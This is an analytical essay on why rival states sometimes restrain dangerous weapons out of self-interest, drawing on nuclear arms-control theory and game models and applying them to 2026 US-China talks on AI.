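# Self-interest as a basis for great-power restraint on dangerous technologies

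## What interest-based restraint is, and the main cases

Powerful states have occasionally limited their own most dangerous weapons, usually because they judged that the limits would make them safer or better placed against their rivals, and seldom out of goodwill. But agreeing that a weapon is dangerous does not reliably lead to limits. On 19 November 2026 the presidents of the United States, China and Russia met in Shenzhen and reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", a statement first endorsed by Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev in 1985. According to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), their joint statement contained no steps towards limits on their arsenals. The three governments would seem to have good reason to stop preparing for a war they agree nobody can win, so either they do not fully believe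 what they reaffirmed, or sharing that belief is not enough by itself to produce limits.

### The definition

Interest-based restraint is a state's decision not to build, deploy, use or spread something because it expects to be better off that way, given what its rivals will do. The rivals' response matters most. If a government builds a missile shield, for example, its rival will probably build more missiles to get through it. The government should therefore compare having a shield against a larger missile force with having no shield against the present one. Restraint is in its interest if it prefers the second, even if the shield looks attractive on its own.

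According to the essay *The Purposes of Arms Control*, in the mid-1960s Lyndon Johnson wanted an agreement with the Soviet Union to limit anti-ballistic missiles (interceptors meant to shoot down incoming missiles) because a race to build them threatened to be expensive and unpopular. He did not want to hold back alone because he feared that conservatives at home would punish him for it.

Interest-based restraint does not require trust. The Brookings Institution, a Washington research organisation, has kept up unofficial talks with Chinese experts on AI and national security through periods of high tension between the US and Chinese governments. Its *From Geneva AI security and US China dialogue* (2026) attributes the talks' survival to "mutual interest, not mutual trust".

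Other motives can produce the same behaviour. A government acting from moral conviction would give up a weapon even if it expected to lose by it, and one acting from legal duty would keep a treaty that no longer serves its interests. Incapacity can also be mistaken for restraint, when a government simply lacks the money, knowledge or materials to develop a technology. This mistake is easy to make in AI, where the United States restricts the sale of advanced chips to China. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said in November 2026 that the Chinese were "probably many years behind" in making their own, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. If he is right, a slower Chinese AI programme would be weak evidence that Beijing had chosen to go slowly.

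In principle, one can tell the motives apart by watching what a state does when the payoff changes, but in practice they are mixed, often within one government. Some of Richard Nixon's officials wanted to limit missile defences because they thought them dangerous in anyone's hands. Others had concluded that Congress would not pay for a large American system, so they wanted to keep the Soviet system small too. It seems reasonable to call a case interest-based when expected advantage was the main reason for restraint, even if it was not the only one.

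### What states hold back from, and how

States have limited the building, use, deployment and spread of weapons, sometimes alone, sometimes by tacit understanding and sometimes by treaty. Nixon unilaterally ended the American programme to build offensive biological weapons in 1969. During the Second World War, Germany, Britain and the United States all held large stocks of poison gas but did not use it against one another on the battlefield, largely because each side expected the other to answer in kind. This limit on use was tacit, and the United States had not even ratified the 1925 protocol that banned using gas. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 formally limited deployment to two interceptor bases for each superpower, later one, but allowed both to continue research. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 limited the spread of nuclear weapons by having its nuclear-armed members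 promise not to hand theirs to anyone else.

Arms control is any agreed or tacit limit between rivals on weapons or their use, whether or not it reduces numbers. The tacit restraint on gas warfare in the Second World War counts as arms control. Nixon's 1969 decision to renounce biological weapons does not, because he asked nothing of Moscow in return, though he may well have thought it left the United States better off.

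The difference between building and using matters for AI because countries can promise to limit how they use it while racing to build it without restriction. Bessent said that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed in November 2026 that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. He also said that this had "nothing to do with competition" and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead.

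### Terms from nuclear strategy

Most of the theory and vocabulary comes from the nuclear age. Deterrence means preventing an act by making the actor expect more harm than gain from it. Suppose a government expects to gain G from an attack, and estimates that retaliation has probability p and would do damage C. Deterrence holds while p × C is larger than G. With nuclear weapons, C is enormous, so deterrence is most likely to fail when p is low. An attacker that could destroy the other side's missiles on the ground might hope to escape retaliation.

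A second-strike force removes that hope because its weapons would survive an attack and could still inflict unacceptable damage on the attacker. Missile submarines are well suited to this role because they are hard to find, unlike large missiles at fixed sites, which other missiles can hit. By the same reasoning, many strategists count effective missile defence as an offensive weapon, even though it kills nobody, because a state that had it could strike first and rely on it to stop whatever missiles the victim had left.

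Strategic stability is a condition in which no side gains by striking first in a crisis (crisis stability) or by a sudden build-up (arms-race stability). Crisis stability fails when governments fear that they will lose their missiles unless they fire them soon. Two states can have crisis stability but lack arms-race stability if, for example, their submarines are safe this year but each suspects that the other is close to developing a way to find them. Thomas Schelling, Morton Halperin and Hedley Bull, who worked out the classical theory of arms control, wanted agreements that would make mutual nuclear deterrence more stable. Critics reply that weapons do not divide neatly into stabilising and destabilising types, or that governments cannot tell which type a rival is deploying.

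Diplomats use the phrase "strategic stability" far more loosely. After the Trump-Xi summit in Washington in September 2026, the White House issued a fact sheet announcing "a constructive relationship of strategic stability", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The fact sheet also covered shipping tolls and petroleum products, and the quoted wording doesn't commit either side to a particular kind of missile force.

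The security dilemma is the problem that what one state does to feel safe makes another feel less safe, even if neither wants war. It is at its worst when a state's best available protection is a weapon that could also be used to attack, because its neighbour cannot tell which use the state intends.

A limit eases the dilemma only if each side can tell that the other is keeping it. States verify this by satellite, through inspectors or by exchanging data, and the difficulty depends partly on what the treaty forbids. Before the ABM Treaty, some American officials argued for banning missile defences altogether, because a total ban would also outlaw tests and leave almost no room for hidden cheating. The treaty that Nixon signed allowed some testing, so the negotiators had to include technical definitions that covered details such as the power of search radars. Inspection thorough enough to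 prove compliance may also weaken the inspected state by revealing its secrets, a problem known as the transparency-security trade-off.

### Why the argument is now about AI

A transformative technology is one that could change economies and the balance of military power as much as industrialisation did. Nuclear weapons transformed war but not most of the economy. Advanced AI might change both, which is one reason the comparison between the two is popular and disputed. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about AI. She reports that critics of the comparison object that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, whereas AI has uses everywhere. They also object that AI is digital and hard to detect, that private companies and other non-state actors do much of the research, that people disagree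 about the risks, and that progress is fast and hard to predict. Hatz still thinks the comparison is useful, partly because researchers learn something when they find that a nuclear policy would fail for AI.

These differences affect whether restraint serves a state's interests. A government that holds back from a general-purpose technology gives up civilian benefits along with the weapon. If it cannot see what its rival is developing, it cannot know whether it is holding back alone.

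Superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work, would raise the stakes further. (The Trump administration uses "super intelligence", or SI, for AI in general, so an official agreement on SI need not concern such systems.) The first state to have it might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on every rival and keep that position. That prospect creates a commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides prefer fails because one of them will have reason to break it once its power has grown. The nuclear superpowers avoided the worst of this problem because second-strike forces kept each side vulnerable whatever the other built. Hatz cites Boudreaux and colleagues, who argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and saw a common interest in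 stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. They doubt that the major powers will reach a similar agreement on AI without first sharing some idea of what stability in AI would mean.

Leaders and analysts disagree about whether limits are the right goal. Before the September summit Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", while Xi called for keeping it under human control, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, favour talks between the two governments, but only as a modest exchange of technical practice on matters such as cybersecurity, well short of an arms-control deal.

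### The cases in order of date

Most of the evidence comes from the following episodes. They include a failure, the Baruch Plan, and a lapse, the end of New START.

- 1922: the leading naval powers agree in Washington to limit battleships and fortified Pacific bases, with six tons of battleship for Japan to every ten for the United States.
- 1946: the United States proposes the Baruch Plan, which would give an international body a monopoly of dangerous nuclear work, and the Soviet Union refuses.
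- 1963: the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground.
- 1968: the Non-Proliferation Treaty opens for signature; members without nuclear weapons undertake not to acquire them.
- April 1972: states begin to sign the Biological Weapons Convention, a ban on making and stockpiling such weapons that has no inspection system.
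- May 1972: the United States and the Soviet Union limit missile defences in the ABM Treaty.
- May 1972: the same two states freeze their numbers of long-range missile launchers for five years.
- May 1972: their navies get common rules, in the Incidents at Sea Agreement, for avoiding collisions and provocations.
- 1987: Reagan and Gorbachev agree in the INF Treaty to eliminate their land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres.
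- May 2024: American and Chinese officials hold their governments' first talks on AI, in Geneva, and issue no joint statement, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*.
- November 2024: Joe Biden and Xi affirm the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024).
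- February 2026: New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expires with no agreed successor, as Gulf News' *'No winners in nuclear war'* noted.
- May 2026: China announces a new government dialogue on AI after Trump's visit.
- September 2026: Trump and Xi set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and agree to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents.
- November 2026: Trump and Xi agree, by Bessent's account, on human involvement in major military decisions, though no written statement from the talks mentions it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

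### Three views and five questions

There are three competing explanations for this record. According to the shared-danger view, rivals restrain themselves when they see that a weapon threatens its owner as well as its target, and diplomacy's task is to find limits that make both sides safer. According to the advantage view, states accept only the limits that favour them and drop those limits when they no longer do. According to the learning view, governments do not know in advance what is in their interest, and find out through crises, repeated talks and experts' arguments.

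A single treaty can fit all of these views. Nixon's State Department saw missile defence as a threat to stability. Officials in the Pentagon came to see the ABM Treaty as a way to hold back Soviet interceptors until the United States was ready to deploy its own. Moscow had at first rebuffed Johnson's proposal for limits but later agreed to talk. We therefore can't tell which view is right by counting treaties, but the views differ on five questions.

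The shared-danger view predicts restraint where neither side believes it can win, and explains much less where one government hopes for a decisive strategic advantage. Even two governments that fear the same weapon may prefer to keep building if they cannot check on each other without exposing themselves. The learning view depends heavily on whether argument and expert advice can reveal a shared danger before a crisis does, and so does its usefulness for a technology whose first crisis might be very destructive. Any appeal to a state's interest assumes that somebody inside the state pursues it, but the militaries, officials and companies that build and operate a weapon may have their own interests and may not want restraint. The views also differ on whether agreements last when power and leaders change. The advantage view predicts that they will lapse soon after they stop being advantageous,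 whereas the learning view allows for habits and institutions that outlive the original reason for a treaty.

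## The view that shared danger makes rivals restrain themselves

The shared-danger view starts from the fact that both sides can lose a war. Two governments may be enemies in every other respect and still prefer an uneasy peace to a nuclear exchange, so each has a reason to help prevent one. Sometimes the best way to prevent it is to make the other side safer.

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1960), an economist who worked on nuclear strategy, defined winning as gaining by one's own standards, which doesn't require the adversary to lose. In the preface to a later edition, he recalled that this idea had not been obvious even to John Strachey, a former defence minister in Britain's Labour government who was writing a book on disarmament. Strachey told him on a visit that he had always known enemies could have common interests, but had assumed these were separate from the conflict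 itself.

*Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), by Schelling and Morton Halperin, describes the aims of arms control as making war less likely, limiting its violence if it comes, and cutting the cost of preparing for it. *The Future of Arms Control*, an article from the same period, treats arms control as an extension of ordinary strategy towards "collaboration with potential enemies", and says it may not reduce the level of armament.

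Gallagher writes in *Re-thinking the Unthinkable* that Schelling and Halperin believed the danger of nuclear war depended more on the kind of forces each side had than on how many weapons there were or who was ahead. They wanted the superpowers to help each other keep secure retaliatory forces and reliable command systems, by treaty or by tacit restraint. Gallagher traces the idea of partial limits, rather than complete disarmament, to a State Department committee that Robert Oppenheimer chaired in the early 1950s. The committee proposed limits that would free both sides from the fear of a "sudden knock-out blow".

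### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

Schelling worked out much of the reasoning behind this advice in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958). He imagined a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly, but either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to.

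Schelling gave the problem numbers. In the table, A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | B waits | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 1, 1 | −0.5, 0.5 |
| **A attacks** | 0.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

Both sides prefer peace, worth 1, to a successful surprise attack, worth 0.5. If each were sure that the other saw this, neither would attack. But suppose A thinks there is a probability p that B will attack anyway, through madness or accident, or because A has misjudged what B wants. Being attacked while waiting is worth −0.5 to A, and if both attack, A gets 0. Waiting therefore has an expected value of (1 − p) × 1 + p × (−0.5), or 1 − 1.5p, and attacking has an expected value of (1 − p) × 0.5 + p × 0, or 0.5 − 0.5p. Attacking is better for A once p exceeds 0.5.

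More generally, let h be both the gain from a successful surprise attack and the loss from suffering one. A then does better by attacking when p exceeds 1 − h. If h is 0.1, A's suspicion must exceed 90% before attacking is the better choice. If h is 0.9, a suspicion of just over 10% is enough to start a war that both sides would have preferred to avoid.

Schelling's calculation gave two outcomes with no gradual escalation between them, although he had set out to show that fear feeds on itself, with each round of "he thinks we think" adding to the danger. If both sides know the basic probabilities, and these are too low to justify an attack by either, neither side's fear gives the other anything more to fear. If the probability is high enough to make one side attack, the other sees this and attacks too.

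He did get a spiral once he added a warning system that makes mistakes. An operator may mistake a seagull for a bomber or a bomber for a seagull, and with a given radar, a government can make one error rarer only by making the other more common. If A becomes more afraid, it will launch on weaker evidence, which makes it more likely to attack B over a false alarm. B then has more to fear from A, so it lowers its own standard of evidence. Both governments are now closer to war, even though each responded sensibly to the danger it faced.

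The rivals would be better off if both agreed to wait for stronger evidence, but neither could easily check that the other was doing so. Inspectors can count radars and bombers, but they can't see how sure a general will want to be before he gives the order.

### Why a state might want its enemy's missiles to survive

Since governments can't easily tell how nervous their rivals are, Schelling looked for safety in the weapons themselves. Suppose B moves its missiles into hardened silos, so that it would lose 0.1 instead of 0.5 in a surprise attack. If the other payoffs stay the same, B now gains by striking first only if it puts the chance of an attack by A above five in six, so protecting B's missiles makes A safer.

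A state may even benefit from paying for its rival's missile silos. Schelling compared the two sides to business partners who distrust each other and keep separate padlocks on a shared vault. If one cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him, because otherwise they can't do business. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, recalls that some American analysts argued in the late 1950s and early 1960s that both sides would benefit if the Soviet Union hardened its missiles. He adds that a state loses some of its power to coerce a rival by making it less vulnerable, and that the rival may feel freer to cause trouble elsewhere.

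The same reasoning led Schelling to welcome the missile submarine. The US Navy was urgently trying to find Soviet submarines, and he agreed that it had to, if only to learn how well its own could hide. But he thought Americans should hope that both sides would fail. He also reversed the usual moral ranking of weapons. He considered a missile defensive if it could destroy a city but not another missile, because it gave its owner no reason to strike first. In effect the two countries had exchanged their populations as hostages, and the ABM Treaty later helped keep those populations exposed.

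On this view, disarmament does not always help, as Schelling showed with simple arithmetic. Suppose a country needs 100 surviving missiles to deter an attack, and each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying one of the country's missiles. If the country starts with 200 missiles, the attacker must destroy half, which takes a little over 200 missiles. With 400, the attacker must destroy three-quarters, which takes more than 800. With 800, the attacker must destroy seven-eighths, which takes more than 2,400. So a limit of 800 missiles on each side is more stable than a limit of 200. Schelling warned that the example was too simple to make a case for arms races, but it does show that the cheapest force is not always the one that makes war least likely. The aims that he and Halperin set for arms control can therefore conflict.

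At least one leader seems to have reasoned similarly in a real crisis. When Nikita Khrushchev offered to withdraw his missiles from Cuba in 1962, he also assured John F. Kennedy that he knew the Soviet Union could not successfully attack the United States. Jervis takes this as an attempt to remove any reason for an American pre-emptive strike.

### The stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma

Schelling's game is a version of the stag hunt, which takes its name from a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag if all of them stay at their posts, but any one of them can leave to chase a rabbit. Everyone prefers a share of the stag. A hunter leaves only if he fears that somebody else will. For two states deciding whether to arm, the payoffs might be:

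| Stag hunt | B restrains itself | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains itself** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A arms** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

With these numbers, A should hold back if it thinks B is more likely than not to do the same. The two sides mainly need reassurance.

In the prisoner's dilemma, arming alone is worth more than mutual restraint:

| Prisoner's dilemma | B restrains itself | B arms |
|---|---|---|
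| **A restrains itself** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A arms** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Here each side does better by arming, whatever the other does, so both arm and get 1 each when they could have had 3 each. Reassurance makes no difference, because A would want to arm even if it were certain that B would not.

It can be hard to tell which game a government is playing. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 on whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If Britain alone built one, it would gain a defensive advantage. If Russia alone built one, Britain would be much worse off. If both did, Britain would waste its money but be no less safe. The author favoured building. He never considered what would happen if neither country built, so we can't tell whether Britain would have liked that best, as in the stag hunt, or only second best.

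### When restraint pays in repeated play

Restraint is more achievable in a prisoner's dilemma if the same two states expect to meet again. Let T (temptation) be the payoff for arming while the other side holds back, R (reward) the payoff for mutual restraint, P (punishment) the payoff when both arm, and S the payoff for holding back alone. Let δ be the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a payoff in the next round is worth compared with the same payoff now. It is low if a government is impatient or doubts that there will be a next round.

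Suppose each side will hold back until the other arms, and will then arm for good. A government that keeps to restraint expects:

R + δR + δ²R + … = R / (1 − δ)

A government that arms now gets T once and P ever after:

T + δP + δ²P + … = T + δP / (1 − δ)

Restraint is at least as good when R / (1 − δ) ≥ T + δP / (1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) and rearranging gives:

δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

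With R = 3 and P = 1, δ must be at least 1/3 if the temptation is 4, and at least 7/9 if it is 10. (S would presumably fall as T rose, but it does not enter this condition.) If a government cares about the future as much as the present, δ is the probability of another round. Restraint can then survive a chance of up to two in three that this round is the last if the temptation is 4, but only up to two in nine if it is 10.

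The formula also supports the main claim of the shared-danger view, that a more dangerous arms race makes restraint easier to sustain, provided that both governments see the danger and believe that a breach would set off the race. Suppose an unrestrained race is worth −3 to each side instead of 1, and being the only one to hold back is worse still. With a temptation payoff of 4, the required δ falls from 1/3 to 1/7.

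Shared danger can encourage threats as well as restraint. If a complete breakdown becomes worse for each side than being the only one to give way, the game becomes Chicken, named after the contest in which two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Jervis points out that each side then has a reason to look reckless, because an opponent who believes it will not give way has to do so instead.

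In *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), the political scientist Robert Axelrod described two tournaments he had run, in which computer programs submitted by game theorists and others played the prisoner's dilemma against one another many times. A very simple program, tit for tat, won both. It cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's last move. It can never outscore its opponent in a match, but it earned the most points overall because it settled into long runs of cooperation with many other programs.

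Axelrod found similar restraint in the trenches of the First World War, where British and German units that faced each other for weeks often avoided shooting to kill. They had no treaty and little reason for goodwill, but each could retaliate the next day if the other attacked.

Reciprocity of this kind works better if neither side can gain much from a single breach. Jervis therefore recommends splitting one large bargain into a series of small ones, so that each side can see whether the other has kept its word before risking anything more.

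### Jervis's four worlds

The tables do not show why arming alone should be so tempting, or holding back alone so damaging. Jervis's answer depends on whether the weapons give offence or defence the advantage, and whether a state can tell offensive forces from defensive ones. Offence has the advantage when it is easier to destroy the other side's forces and take its territory than to protect one's own. Combining the two variables gives four possible worlds, and Jervis described nuclear forces that would produce each.

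| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **States cannot tell offensive from defensive forces** | Most dangerous: land-based missiles with several warheads each | Fairly safe: well-protected land-based missiles with one warhead each |
| **States can tell them apart** | Aggression is possible, but there is warning: missile submarines that the enemy can find | Safest: missile submarines that nobody can find |

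A land-based missile with several separately aimed warheads can destroy several similar missiles, but a single warhead might destroy it in its silo, so whoever fires first may gain a great deal. An observer also can't tell what the missile is for, since it can hit silos in a first strike or cities in retaliation. If each missile has only one warhead and sits in a strong silo, the attacker has to use more than one missile to destroy each enemy missile. This makes striking first unattractive, but a neighbour still can't be sure why a state wants more missiles.

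With submarines, the weapons needed to deter an attack differ from those needed to disarm a rival. A submarine's missiles can retaliate against cities, but they are not much use against other submarines, which are difficult to find without sensors and hunting vessels. A state that wants only deterrence can buy the missiles without the anti-submarine forces, and its rival can see the difference. But if anti-submarine forces are effective, an aggressor might use them to disarm its victim. Even a peaceful state would then be tempted to build some, and might not understand why others felt threatened. Jervis also concedes that the distinction is not perfect, because navies hunt submarines for other reasons, such as protecting merchant ships.

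The 1922 naval agreements show that states can sometimes create such a distinction. Jervis writes that Japan's smaller fleet could still protect its home waters but could not defeat the American fleet far from them. He adds that the lack of fortified American bases in the Pacific made Japan harder to attack.

Leaders' beliefs about weapons may matter more than what the weapons can do. Trenches and machine guns gave defenders a large advantage by 1914, but most European leaders expected quick victories for whoever attacked first. Jervis thinks they could have lived in the safest of his worlds, yet they behaved as if they were in the most dangerous. But he suspects that the 1950s would have been more dangerous if leaders had fully understood that American and Soviet bombers were vulnerable enough to invite a first strike. Better strategic analysis does not always make a crisis safer, at least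 while the weapons remain vulnerable.

### Why superiority might be pointless

Although no one can reliably defend a city against a large nuclear attack, Jervis argues that second-strike forces make the situation work as if defence had the advantage. Both sides can have such forces at once. Each can protect its forces for much less than the other would spend trying to destroy them, and neither gains by shooting first. When he wrote, deterring a direct attack cost the United States less than one per cent of its national product. Scholars call the broader claim, that secure nuclear arsenals have changed what states can gain from military competition, the nuclear-revolution thesis.

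Kenneth Waltz, a leading theorist of international politics, argued in *Nuclear Myths and Political Realities* (1990) that once two states have second-strike forces, comparing how many weapons they have is pointless. If a government can destroy its rival's main cities even after suffering the worst possible attack, another thousand missiles on either side change nothing important. It could then accept limits, or even have fewer weapons than its rival, without losing any security.

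One objection Jervis considered is that a state with more weapons could fight a limited nuclear war, destroying an isolated base or wearing down the other side's missiles while sparing its cities. He replied that no government would start such a war unless it was confident that the other side would keep to the same rules, and that the United States could discourage the attempt simply by insisting that any nuclear war would get out of control.

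The other objection is that allies and enemies may see a larger missile force as a sign of power, and that this belief gives the country with more missiles real influence. Jervis thought this influence worked best when both sides acknowledged it. If the side with fewer missiles convinces its opponent that it doesn't care about the difference, the opponent can't expect it to back down.

This second reply seems less convincing to the extent that it needs the weaker side to persuade everyone, including its own politicians. Jervis himself saw some evidence that Moscow was not satisfied with deterrence and wanted to be able to defend itself. His case also requires second-strike forces to stay secure, and critics dispute this by pointing to accurate missiles and better sensors.

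### Divided governments, hidden moves and last rounds

In the models, each state is a single player with settled preferences. Schelling knew that real governments are not like this, and wrote that a decision in a crisis may depend on who happens to be in the room, which studies are complete and how forcefully someone argues. He also showed that when a group votes on whether to attack, it can produce the spiral of fear that his calculating individuals avoided, because more members vote to attack as fear grows.

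He had a fairly good reply about haste and error. If a government knows its forces will survive an attack, it does not have to decide within minutes whether a warning is real, and a confused committee has time to correct itself. Like most other policies, this does not protect anyone from a leader who wants a war.

The assumption about preferences is harder to defend. Gallagher objects that this school treats political beliefs as fixed facts from which experts can calculate the right limits. Officials in the Reagan administration blamed the danger on aggressive Soviet leaders rather than vulnerable missiles, so they wanted forces that could fight and win. She doubts that evidence alone could have settled such a dispute. But she accepts that people with opposed theories sometimes support the same agreement for different reasons, and the school's defenders can fairly reply that this is all they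 need. Her criticism weakens the hope that technical analysis will produce agreement more than it weakens the claim that a common interest exists.

That interest may vary in strength. In *The Stunning Impact of Bob Jervis*, Gavin recalls his surprise on realising that Jervis had come to think the security dilemma did not cause the Cold War. If two states really want incompatible things, making both feel safe will not end their rivalry. Some governments may even prefer racing over mutual restraint, in which case no bargain is possible.

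States that do want a bargain must still decide who gives up what. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, points out that if a government seems eager for limits, its rival may demand political concessions in return, for example over Ukraine. The payoff tables leave out this problem because they contain only one cooperative outcome. Schelling and Halperin expected haggling despite a shared interest, even after a treaty was in force. They saw disputes about compliance as further negotiations over what the rules meant and what should happen if someone broke them.

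Reciprocity also depends on knowing what the other side has done. The programs in Axelrod's tournaments had accurate information about each move. If two states play tit for tat and one wrongly believes the other has cheated, it retaliates, the other answers, and they can keep taking turns punishing each other over a mistake. *Arms Races and Cooperation*, a study of nineteenth- and twentieth-century arms races that did not end in war, lists deception, poor intelligence, misinterpretation, and weak control over one's own forces as sources of such trouble.

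The usual reply is to design limits that can tolerate some error. Schelling and Halperin thought verification adequate if it would catch a militarily important breach in time to respond, and they were willing to tolerate small ones. Schelling's argument about missile numbers supports this view. A secret advantage of two or three to one might be enough for a successful first strike when both sides have few missiles. When both have many, a cheater might need an advantage of ten to one, which would be much harder to hide.

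Finally, a repeated game requires another round, and Jervis argues that whether a state gets one depends largely on how well it can survive being cheated. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could wait behind the Channel until an aggressor had shown its intentions. Austria had strong neighbours and feared that revolution would spread, so it claimed a right to intervene in other states early. Second-strike forces put both nuclear superpowers in something closer to Britain's position, because either could still retaliate after a surprise attack. This is a strong reply where such forces exist, but it doesn't cover a grab that would end the game by leaving the victim unable to retaliate.

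## The view that states accept only the limits that favour them

Second-strike forces protect a state only as long as its rival cannot find and destroy them, and the rival is free to spend money on learning how. According to the advantage view, it usually will, because governments both arm and negotiate to become stronger than each other.

### Gray's paradox

The strategist Colin Gray made the best-known argument for this view in *House of Cards: Why Arms Control Must Fail* (1992). He argued that governments want arms control with states they might have to fight, but the disputes over territory, allies or ideology that lead these rivals to arm also lead them to seek an advantage in any agreement. States on good terms could agree easily but have little reason to bother. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, recalls Gray's saying that arms control works best when it is needed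 least, and adds that the United States neither wants nor needs such treaties with Britain or France.

If Gray is right, we can't infer much from how often treaties and calm go together, because better relations may have produced both. The INF Treaty of 1987 fits this reading fairly well, since Mikhail Gorbachev was already trying to wind down the Cold War when he signed it. The agreements of 1972 fit it badly, because less than three weeks before Richard Nixon signed them in Moscow, he had ordered the mining of the harbours of North Vietnam, a Soviet ally.

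Gray could reply that the 1972 limits didn't restrict the important parts of the competition. That may be true, but this reply makes his claim hard to test, because he can dismiss any treaty between friends as unnecessary and any treaty between enemies as unimportant. He also seems to treat hostility as a single quantity. Two states can want incompatible things in Berlin or Taiwan and still both want to avoid an accidental war. The paradox is more persuasive for limits that would affect who wins a war than for those that only make accidents less likely.

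Trachtenberg, a former Pentagon official, applies the argument to China and Russia. The United States is content with the existing international order, so it uses "stability" to mean that nobody should overturn that order by force. Beijing and Moscow want to replace it. He cites China's nuclear build-up, its pressure on Taiwan, and Vladimir Putin's talk of an "irreconcilable struggle" over a new world order. He would keep talking to both governments but wouldn't negotiate, and he expects more dialogue would probably expose new disagreements.

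His evidence supports the claim that both governments want more influence and want the United States to have less, but it doesn't show that they would refuse every limit on weapons. The Soviet Union also wanted a different world order, and it signed several treaties. China's build-up is ambiguous, because a government that only feared losing a small arsenal to an American first strike would also build more missiles. Trachtenberg contrasts Soviet leaders, who used the ABM Treaty to seek an advantage, with American officials who believed in mutual vulnerability, but some of Nixon's officials also wanted the treaty for competitive reasons.

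### Limits that curb what the rival does best

In *The Purposes of Arms Control*, the historian John Maurer explains that people who all claim to support arms control want such different things from it because they disagree about what causes wars.

| Supposed cause of war | Purpose of limits | How long limits should last |
|---|---|---|
| Arms industries, militaries and the attitudes they encourage | Disarmament: shrink the arsenals and the interests behind them | Each agreement is a step towards the next |
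| Weapons that reward attacking first | Stability: restrict those weapons and permit safer ones | Permanently, because the weapon stays dangerous |
| Aggressive states | Advantage: keep peaceful states stronger than aggressive ones | Until circumstances change |

A government may take the advantage approach out of a sincere wish for peace. If it believes that its rival is likely to start a war, keeping that rival weak looks like a way to prevent one. But the rival may believe the same about it. Maurer also reports doubts about whether a modest military lead deters anyone, particularly when even a small nuclear arsenal might be enough to deter an attack.

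The simplest way to gain an advantage is to impose unequal limits, as Rome did on Carthage and the victors of the First World War did on Germany. A state facing a rival of similar strength can use a subtler method and propose equal limits on something the rival does better. Maurer adds that limits can slow a race until conditions improve, push a land power into competing at sea, or turn a contest over numbers into one over quality.

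The five-year freeze on missile launchers in 1972 shows how a limit can favour a state that accepts it. The Soviet Union was building launchers quickly and the United States was not, so the United States gave up little that it planned to build. The freeze also left both sides free to make missiles more accurate and to put several warheads on each, areas in which the United States was ahead.

It is less obvious why the other side would sign, but Maurer describes several possible reasons. A government might be tricked, or its leader might be weak at home and need the credit for a treaty, as some observers think Gorbachev did. Each side might also get a different advantage, as in 1922, when the United States got the larger fleet and Japan got safer home waters. Or the two governments may make opposite bets about the future.

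A formula from the political scientist Joseph Grieco's *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (1988) helps to show how much room this leaves for agreement. Let V be what a state gains from a deal, W what its rival gains, and k how much the state minds falling behind. The deal is then worth:

U = V − k(W − V)

Suppose both states gain something. The first accepts if U is above zero, which means that V/W must exceed k/(1 + k). If the rival minds falling behind equally, it applies the same test to W/V. Both accept only if:

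k/(1 + k) < V/W < (1 + k)/k

If k is 1, either side can gain up to twice as much as the other. If k is 9, the larger gain can be only about 11% more than the smaller. So even governments that care a great deal about relative strength can agree, but they need to split the gains almost evenly and measure them the same way. That is difficult when one side has bigger missiles and the other has more accurate ones.

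If a treaty only shifts strength from one side to the other, one side's gain is the other's loss (W = −V), and no deal can benefit both. Both might still sign if each thinks the shift will favour it, but at least one of them is wrong and will have a reason to leave when it finds out. The two sides signed the 1972 freeze partly because each expected to gain. In the following years the Soviet Union put multiple warheads on its large missiles, and American critics began to argue that the limits had left US missiles vulnerable.

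### The search for a first strike

The superpowers kept racing after both had second-strike forces, and much of their later spending went on counterforce, the ability to destroy an enemy's nuclear weapons before it can use them. If second-strike forces made superiority pointless, as Kenneth Waltz argued, both should have lost interest in the race by then.

Brendan Green's *The Revolution That Failed* (2020) studies the American side of this competition in the second half of the Cold War. The United States paid for more accurate missiles and better ways to track Soviet submarines, which makes little sense if neither could affect the outcome of a war. Green argues that American leaders were unsure the stalemate would survive new technology. He also thinks that competing well can bring benefits without a war, such as holding an alliance together or making crises less likely.

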